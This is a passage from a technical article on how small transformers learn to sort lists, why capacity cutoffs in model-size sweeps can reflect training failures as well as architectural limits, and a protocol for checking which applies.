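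Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer but kept its MLP. Some models still sorted every list, while others got almost none right, even though all of them had seen the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Removing the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every model.

In the models that don't need the second attention layer, which the paper calls single-stage, the first head attends most to the next number and less to several numbers just above it. If the current number is 40 and the remaining ones are 47, 52 and 90, the head mostly copies a mixture of 47 and 52. The rest of the model then has to select the candidate that comes first, and it often selects correctly even when the head attends most to the wrong one. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the two MLPs and the output matrix make this selection, but they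 did not trace how.

The two-stage models use the first layer's result to narrow the second layer's search. If the first head attends to 52 by mistake, its result still limits the second head's search to numbers between 40 and 52, and the second head attends to 47. This is query composition, since the first layer changes what the second layer searches for.

In the two-stage models, the first head attended most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second did so about 99.5% of the time. At the training length, each head gave more than 4% of its attention to about 1.5 tokens on average, compared with 3.6 for the first head of single-stage models.

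To test this account, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first head to attend to a chosen number and recorded where the second head attended. When the current number was 250, the second head usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen number. That number rose as the chosen number increased, but levelled off at about 300. This is good evidence that the first layer guides the second. The pattern broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250, though, so this guidance can't explain how these models sort tightly packed numbers.

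In the two-stage models, whether the prediction depends on the second attention layer seems to vary with the size of the gap to the next number. When the next number was exactly one higher, most of these models still predicted it without the second layer. For larger gaps, they needed that layer. A second intervention supports this. It redirected the first head's attention to a chosen number without changing the second layer's input, and separately redirected the second head's attention. At a gap of 1, each change could switch the answer to the chosen number on about 20% of inputs. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first head had almost no effect, while redirecting the second nearly always switched the answer.

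### Longer lists are more crowded

The two kinds of model are equally accurate on lists of 16 numbers, but only the two-stage models stay accurate on longer lists. With a vocabulary of 256, they remained almost perfect on lists of up to 256 numbers, although they had trained only on lists of 16.

Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 256, the last column below gives the chance that the three integers just above a given number are all in the list too:

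| Length of list | Average gap | Next three integers all present |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 1 in 610 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 1 in 69 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
| 256 | 1.0 | always |

A model trained on lists of 16 numbers rarely has to choose among several close candidates, and the single-stage models never learned to do so reliably. They failed even on short lists of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116 in random order, so length alone doesn't explain their failure on long lists. On lists eight times the training length, their first head spread its attention over about 8.7 candidates, compared with 3.1 in the two-stage models.

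Training on longer lists also fixes this weakness without a second attention layer. Single-stage models trained on 32 numbers got 89% of tokens right on lists of 32 consecutive integers, and those trained on 64 numbers made no errors on lists of 64 consecutive integers. But longer lists contain fewer large gaps, and models trained on them could handle only smaller ones. Training on very short lists has the opposite problem. With only four numbers per training list, even the two-stage models made errors at some lengths.

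### Which model is the smallest?

The answer depends on what the model has to do. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained one-layer models, and with an embedding width of 64 the results were:

| Model | 16 numbers | Much longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | sorts | fails |
| One layer, two heads | sorts | sorts |
| Two layers, one head each, single-stage | sorts | fails |
| Two layers, one head each, two-stage | sorts | sorts |

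One layer with one head is enough to sort 16 numbers accurately. For longer lists or consecutive integers, the smallest size trained that works is one layer with two heads. Two layers with one head each also work, but only with a favourable seed. A sweep that tests only the training length would not reveal this difference. A search for the smallest circuit would not reveal it either, because it would select the single-stage solution, which uses one fewer attention layer. GPT-2 small also has more than one circuit for indirect object identification, but in sorting the choice between solutions changes the answers.

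One layer with one head can still represent a solution that works at every length if its vectors are wide enough. Let the head's attention score fall by 3 for each step above the current number, and make it extremely low for the current number and anything smaller. For a current number of 40, the number 41 scores −3, 42 scores −6, and so on. Even if every larger number is in the list, the next one gets at least

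$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-6} + \cdots} = 1 - e^{-3} \approx 95\%$$

of the attention. A width equal to the vocabulary size is enough for such a table of scores. Whether a width of 64 is enough for 256 numbers is less clear, but the failure on longer lists doesn't show that sorting needs a second layer or a second head.

A trained model can generalize with a method like this. Huang and colleagues extracted a program with a single attention step from a model that sorted lists longer than those in training. The step favours the smallest number above the current one, and an operation at each position then picks the strongest candidate. If there is no larger number, attention spreads out, and the same operation ends the list. Their training lists varied in length up to about 50, so crowded lists were probably more common than in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments.

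Adding layers doesn't guarantee that a model can sort lists longer than those it was trained on. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained models on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats allowed. Going from two layers to four improved accuracy on lists of 50, but adding more layers didn't help further. On lists of 100, every model sorted fewer than 1% correctly.

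### Spare heads and spare layers

Trained models are more likely to use a spare head than a spare layer. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, either of which was large enough to sort alone. Every model lost most of its accuracy when either head was removed, whereas many two-layer models sorted just as well without their second attention layer. Models with up to three heads per layer also used all their heads, but those with four or eight did not need some of the heads in their second layer.

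The researchers removed heads by setting their output to zero, which can exaggerate a head's importance. But the better results on longer lists don't depend on this test. Every model with two heads per layer kept sorting correctly as lists grew, whether or not it used its second layer.

Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain why the second head helps so much. Urdshals and Urdshals offer a possible reason in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025). They trained one-layer, attention-only models to sort ten numbers from 0 to 50. When neighbours in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, the two heads divided the numbers between them, each copying numbers from its own ranges. A head that covers a narrower range can make its scores fall more steeply from one number to the next, which makes close neighbours easier to tell apart. If the heads in Gatmiry and colleagues' models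 also divide up the numbers, this could help on crowded lists, but nobody has checked whether they do.

How the two heads divide the work depends on the data. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, one head copied every number and the other slightly lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to. Replacing the second head's output with its average raised the loss slightly but did not reduce accuracy, so the rule that training always uses a second head doesn't hold for every sorting model.

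### Steering the model toward one algorithm

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the algorithm in advance by changing the size of the random initial weights. They trained 100 models per setting, with a vocabulary of 128:

| Scale of initial weights, layer 1 | Scale, layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

They suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns first. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second has learned anything useful. Making the second layer's initial weights too large sometimes produced two-stage models that relied too heavily on that layer and did worse on longer lists.

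Vocabulary size and model width also affect which algorithm a model learns. Almost all models with a vocabulary of 64 were single-stage, but most with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage. At a vocabulary of 256, every model of width 32 that learned the task was two-stage, and no model of width 80 was. So greater width can make a model less likely to use a second layer, as it did for the counting method. But here the wider models generalize worse, although they sort equally well at the training length.

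Results varied more among four-layer models. When all layers had the same initial scale, each of the 50 models needed two, three or all four of its attention layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the initial scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 needed only the first. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the models that used more than one layer succeeded.

### Finding the smallest number reverses the result

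Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer design to output only the smallest of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Again, some models needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but here the single-stage models did better on longer lists, so using both layers isn't always better.

Two-stage models make more errors when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models handle those lists better but have more difficulty with repeated numbers. If the second-smallest number occurs n times, the smallest number's attention score must be more than log n higher (about 4.6 for 100 copies) for it to receive more attention than all the copies together. The second layer may help separate the smallest number from the copies, but with 4,096 possible values, crowding near the minimum matters more on the longer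 lists that Gatmiry and colleagues tested.

The split was less clear in a third task. The model received a set of coin values and a target, and had to keep subtracting the largest coin that fitted. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the remainders are 6, 1 and 0. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, as in sorting, but many fell between the two extremes.

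## Telling a limit of the architecture from a failure of training

Some of the two-layer sorting models needed their second attention layer and others didn't, so a model's size alone can't reveal its algorithm. To infer from a capacity cutoff which computation a task requires, a researcher needs three premises. Each has a rival explanation, along with checks that can separate the two:

| Premise | Rival explanation | Checks |
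|---|---|---|
| The smaller models failed. | The researcher ran too few seeds, or the pass mark turned a small difference in accuracy into failure. | More seeds, accuracy per token |
| They failed because no weights would work. | Working weights exist, but training missed them. | A construction or a lower bound, training accuracy |
| The larger model succeeds by the computation the smaller ones lack. | It had a better chance of learning something that both sizes can represent, or it does something else. | Ablation, adding the missing computation to a smaller model |

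### How many failed runs are enough

Suppose one training run in ten succeeds at a given size. Four runs, the number per size in the RASP sweep, would then all fail 66% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a researcher needs 29 runs. If the success rate is p, the number of runs needed is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

| Success rate | Chance that four runs all fail | Runs for a 95% chance of one success |
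|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 4% | 85% | 74 |
| 1% | 96% | 299 |

Success rates this low do occur. Altabaa and colleagues used a task in which a model had to learn the parity of a few fixed positions in a longer string without knowing which positions mattered. At lengths of 64 bits or more, at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each length (five seeds for each of five training-set sizes). They still counted the task as solved, because their rule requires only one success.

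In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how success rates change with model size. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, yet at many sizes they fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when each layer had eight heads, and at two heads per layer when the model had six layers. From there, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped only at a larger size, and a sweep with one run per size would probably have placed the cutoff there. Zhao and colleagues take the smallest size with successful runs as the minimum capacity for the task. If 200 runs at a smaller size all fail, the success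 rate there is probably below 1.5%, but that bound applies only to the training recipe used.

A larger model can also succeed less often than a smaller one. On a second task, counting up from one number to another, the share of successful runs fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs kept getting more accurate.

### Exact match can turn a smooth gain into a jump

If a model outputs ten tokens and its errors are independent, its exact-match accuracy is its per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. Errors are rarely independent, so the last column gives the full range of possible exact-match accuracies. Exact match is lowest when the errors are spread over as many sequences as possible, and highest when every wrong sequence is wrong at all ten tokens.

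| Accuracy per token | Exact match, independent errors | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0–80% |
| 90% | 35% | 0–90% |
| 99% | 90% | 90–99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99–99.9% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts errors by a factor of ten, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. But the first step raises exact match by 55 points and the second by only 9. A steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a cutoff in exact match.

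Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. On arithmetic problems, exact-match accuracy jumped with size across the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

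*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says this explains only some jumps, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. Zhao and colleagues rescored their addition models by the loss on the worst token of each answer, which has no pass/fail threshold, and still found two clusters. The cutoff for reversing a sequence in the small-transformer sweeps can't come from exact-match scoring either, because Weiss and colleagues measured accuracy per token.

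### Solutions that training misses

Once the failures are real, a construction at the smaller size shows that training missed a solution. A lower bound shows that there was none to find, if the failed models meet its conditions. The measured cutoffs vary widely in this respect:

| Task and cutoff | What is known about the smaller models |
|---|---|
| Four blocks of letters, one layer to two | No weights solve it, at any width |
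| Graph distances above 9 edges, two layers to three | No weights solve it in the simplified transformer, if they are nonnegative |
| Associative recall, one layer to two | The lower bound doesn't rule out models as wide as the widest tested |
| Chained lookups, two to six layers | The lower bound rests on a conjecture and doesn't cover models this wide |
| Six or more blocks of letters, four layers and up | Three layers are enough at the tested lengths, given enough width and precision |
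| Histogram without BOS, one head to two | One head is enough |
| Indirect object identification, one head to two | One head is enough |
| Ten-digit addition, about 800 parameters | Fewer parameters are enough |

Only for the four-block language does a proof cover the very models that failed.

A proved limit can also concern something other than depth or heads. Transformers often copy sequences almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, trace this to width and precision. A model that rounds its numbers can tell only finitely many prompts apart, and each prompt leads to one output if the model always picks the likeliest token. For a prompt of m vectors of width d, with entries of size at most r and a rounding step of ε, the number of possible outputs is at most

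$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

Suppose each entry carries 8 bits, the width is 64 and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 16 bits per token. Each prompt vector then carries 512 bits, enough to specify 32 tokens. Beyond 32 output tokens per prompt vector, there are some sequences the model can't produce with any weights. Adding layers, or splitting the same total width into more heads, doesn't change this bound.

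A failure that grows steadily with the size of the problem can still come from training rather than from a limit of the architecture. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) uses a toy language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A model of width 2 with hand-set weights can solve it for any vocabulary size, yet training at a fixed width became harder as the vocabulary grew.

Little theory predicts which solutions training will find. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* proves that if a small transformer can run a C-RASP program, the number of examples a larger one needs grows in proportion to its depth times its width. But the proof assumes a learner that, unlike gradient descent, draws random weights until they fit every example. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, suggest that gradient descent learns shallow, parallel algorithms best. They wrote search algorithms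 directly into the weights of graph neural networks, which proves that solutions exist, and compared these networks with trained ones. Breadth-first search, which explores many nodes at once, was easier to learn than depth-first search, which follows one path at a time.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether theories of what transformers can represent also predict what they learn. Each of seven theories labels a task easy or hard, and the researchers proved many of the missing labels themselves. They then trained a transformer with four layers, four heads per layer and a width of 256 on 19 tasks, at input sizes from 8 to 256. They used training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples and trained each setting with five seeds, for 2,048 steps per run. A task counted as easy if at least one run passed at the largest size.

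A second experiment trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It used three model sizes and nine positional encodings, again with five seeds each. The table shows how many predictions came true:

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same sizes as training | Larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Heads only count earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free languages | Each head copies from one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
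| AC⁰ circuits | Each head copies from one position, earlier or later | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from the first part of the input to the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ circuits | A fixed number of steps, each of which can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Massively parallel computation | Positions exchange limited messages but compute without limit | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
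| Sensitivity | Training struggles if flipping single bits often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

At the training sizes, 34 of the 40 predictions of "hard" were correct (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 predictions of "easy" (57%). Part of this gap arises because the models failed at most tasks, so labelling everything hard would have been right 57% of the time and labelling everything easy 43%. The theories' "hard" predictions still beat their baseline by 28 points, while their "easy" predictions beat theirs by 14. Twelve of the 34 correct "hard" predictions come from two tasks, both about whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, which all six applicable theories predict to be hard.

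The models often failed for reasons other than those the theories give. C-RASP predicts that chained lookups are hard for any number of hops, because its programs can count but can't look up a token by its content. This was wrong for one hop, where the models learned the task at the largest size, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding also handled inputs eight times longer than those in training.

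The models trained by Altabaa and colleagues succeeded on two hops only at length 8 and never succeeded on three, as C-RASP predicted. Yet four layers are enough for up to four hops, and Sanford and colleagues trained four-layer models that learned that many. They used 3.2 million sequences, with an answer at every position and a mixture of short and long chains. Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on at most 65,536 sequences, with one answer per sequence and a single chain length. A lack of layers can't explain the failures, but any of these differences in training could.

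On parity, the models failed to fit even their training data. With eight bits and the largest training set, training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across the five seeds, and guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the models had seen practically all of them many times.

Low training accuracy can mean that the model is too small or that training failed. These models are large enough to compute the parity of eight bits, which needs only one head and about eight hidden units in an MLP, and each of their MLPs has 1,024. Leaving aside layer normalization, weights that solve the task exist, and training did not find them. All runs used the same learning rate, so a different recipe might do better on short strings.

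The theory of sensitivity offers an explanation, which is that weights that compute a function as sensitive as parity lie in narrow, isolated minima of the loss that gradient descent is unlikely to reach. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that when inputs are long enough, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, and the paper concludes that transformers can't learn it at those lengths. If so, a failure of training can be as persistent as a limit of the architecture, and running more seeds won't distinguish the two.

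Other failures disappeared when the training signal changed. In one task, the model read a list of a graph's edges and then had to say whether a given edge was in the list. It failed when only the final answer was labelled. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not, models of the same size passed at every graph size except 128 nodes, where the best run reached 87%. Moving the question also makes the task easier, so the labels alone may not explain the improvement. But two layers can in principle solve the original version. The first gathers the two ends of each edge at one position and the two nodes in question at the last position, and the second looks for a match.

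### More heads, more chances to learn

A larger model may succeed because it is more likely to find a solution that a smaller model could also represent. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The models learned this suddenly, at times that varied by seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller ones never did.

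The sudden improvement coincided with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from a model's first successful saved version into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could already do most of the remaining computation, but it hadn't learned where to attend.

The researchers then trained one-layer models on a task in which each of 16 output bits is the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The loss fell in separate drops as the models learned which inputs mattered for each output bit, and different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the models learned the whole task almost at once.

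In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, no four-layer model made progress in 10,000 steps, but with the added pattern the same models learned immediately. A capacity sweep would have recorded four layers as too few. But the added pattern handles part of the computation that the weights would otherwise have to perform, so this test doesn't prove that the original model can represent the solution. To show that, the researchers would have to remove the pattern gradually and check that the model still works.

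On both tasks, more heads led to a lower final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it. They did not test this directly, but it would be enough to create a cutoff. Suppose each head has a 5% chance of finding a pattern and the model needs only one head that does:

| Heads | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
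|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |

A typical run would fail with 8 heads and succeed with 32, even though one head can represent the solution. Ablation can show that the failure came from training rather than the architecture. If the successful model still works after a researcher removes all but one of its heads, then one head is enough to solve the task.

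The reverse experiment adds the supposedly missing computation to a model that failed. One layer was enough to solve associative recall once its keys included neighbouring tokens. This result is better evidence than the cutoff alone that the second layer normally supplies that information.

A larger model may also apply a rule more consistently without applying the right one. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the rules differ, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always used the simpler rule. The seed still affected which rule a model learned.

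### How reach grows with depth

A cutoff at one size is weak evidence about an algorithm because many algorithms could produce it. Measuring how far models of several depths can reach is more informative. Three tasks have clear predictions:

| Layers | Blocks of letters | Lookups in a chain | Graph distance in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 81 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 243 |
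| 6 | 8 | 16 | 729 |
| Depths at which trained models matched | 1 to 9 | 2 to 5 | 2 and 3 |

The reach grows at a different rate in each task because each layer adds only one count for blocks of letters, but joins two earlier stretches for a chain and three earlier stretches for a path through a graph.

Testing models at several depths can separate algorithms that agree at first. An algorithm that follows one lookup per layer and one that doubles its reach with each added layer both reach one lookup with two layers and two with three. With four layers, the first reaches three lookups and the second reaches four. With six layers, the first reaches five and the second reaches 16. Measuring the growth rate also allows for some waste in training, because if every model uses one layer more than necessary, all the cutoffs move but the rate stays the same.

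The growth law is firm evidence against slower algorithms but much weaker evidence against faster ones. A six-layer model that solves 16 hops can't be following the hops one per layer, however it was trained. But a five-layer model that fails at 16 hops doesn't rule out a faster algorithm, because training may not have found it.

Even a perfect match doesn't identify a single algorithm. Some of the graph models had also learned a shortcut, and the models that combined permutations came close to one construction's rate of growth but used far fewer layers. Training can also get harder as the problem grows, as the toy language of repeated symbols shows.

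### A protocol for capacity sweeps

To interpret a cutoff, a researcher can combine these checks:

1. Write a construction for the smallest size possible and load it into the code that trains the models. This shows whether layer normalization or rounding breaks it. If it works below the cutoff, the failures there came from training.
2. Look for a lower bound and check that the failed models meet its conditions on width, precision, positional encoding and the computation after the heads.
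3. Tune the training separately at each size, including the learning rate, initial weights, order of examples and number of steps. Small architectural choices matter too. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, a four-layer model of width 256 with rotary positional encodings failed on strings of 128 or more bracket pairs, even when it trained on strings of that length. A model half as wide, without positional encodings, trained on at most 32 pairs and worked on up to 256. That was the only success in 135 runs.
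4. Run enough seeds just below the cutoff, and report the share that succeed as well as the best result. If 29 runs all fail, the success rate is probably below 10%.
5. Record training accuracy beside test accuracy, both per token and for whole answers. If training accuracy is low, either the model is too small or training got stuck, and a construction can show which. If it is high but test accuracy is low, the likely causes are too little data or a shortcut.
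6. Test longer inputs and rare ones, especially those on which the candidate algorithms disagree. The one-layer counting models of Zhao and colleagues were almost perfect at lengths up to 30, the longest in training, but every seed failed at length 60, whatever the width. One layer is enough if the test stops at 30, but not if it includes 60.
7. Ablate the successful model to see which heads and layers it needs, then give a failed model the computation it seems to lack. If that change makes it succeed and a similar change elsewhere doesn't, the cutoff probably reflects that computation.
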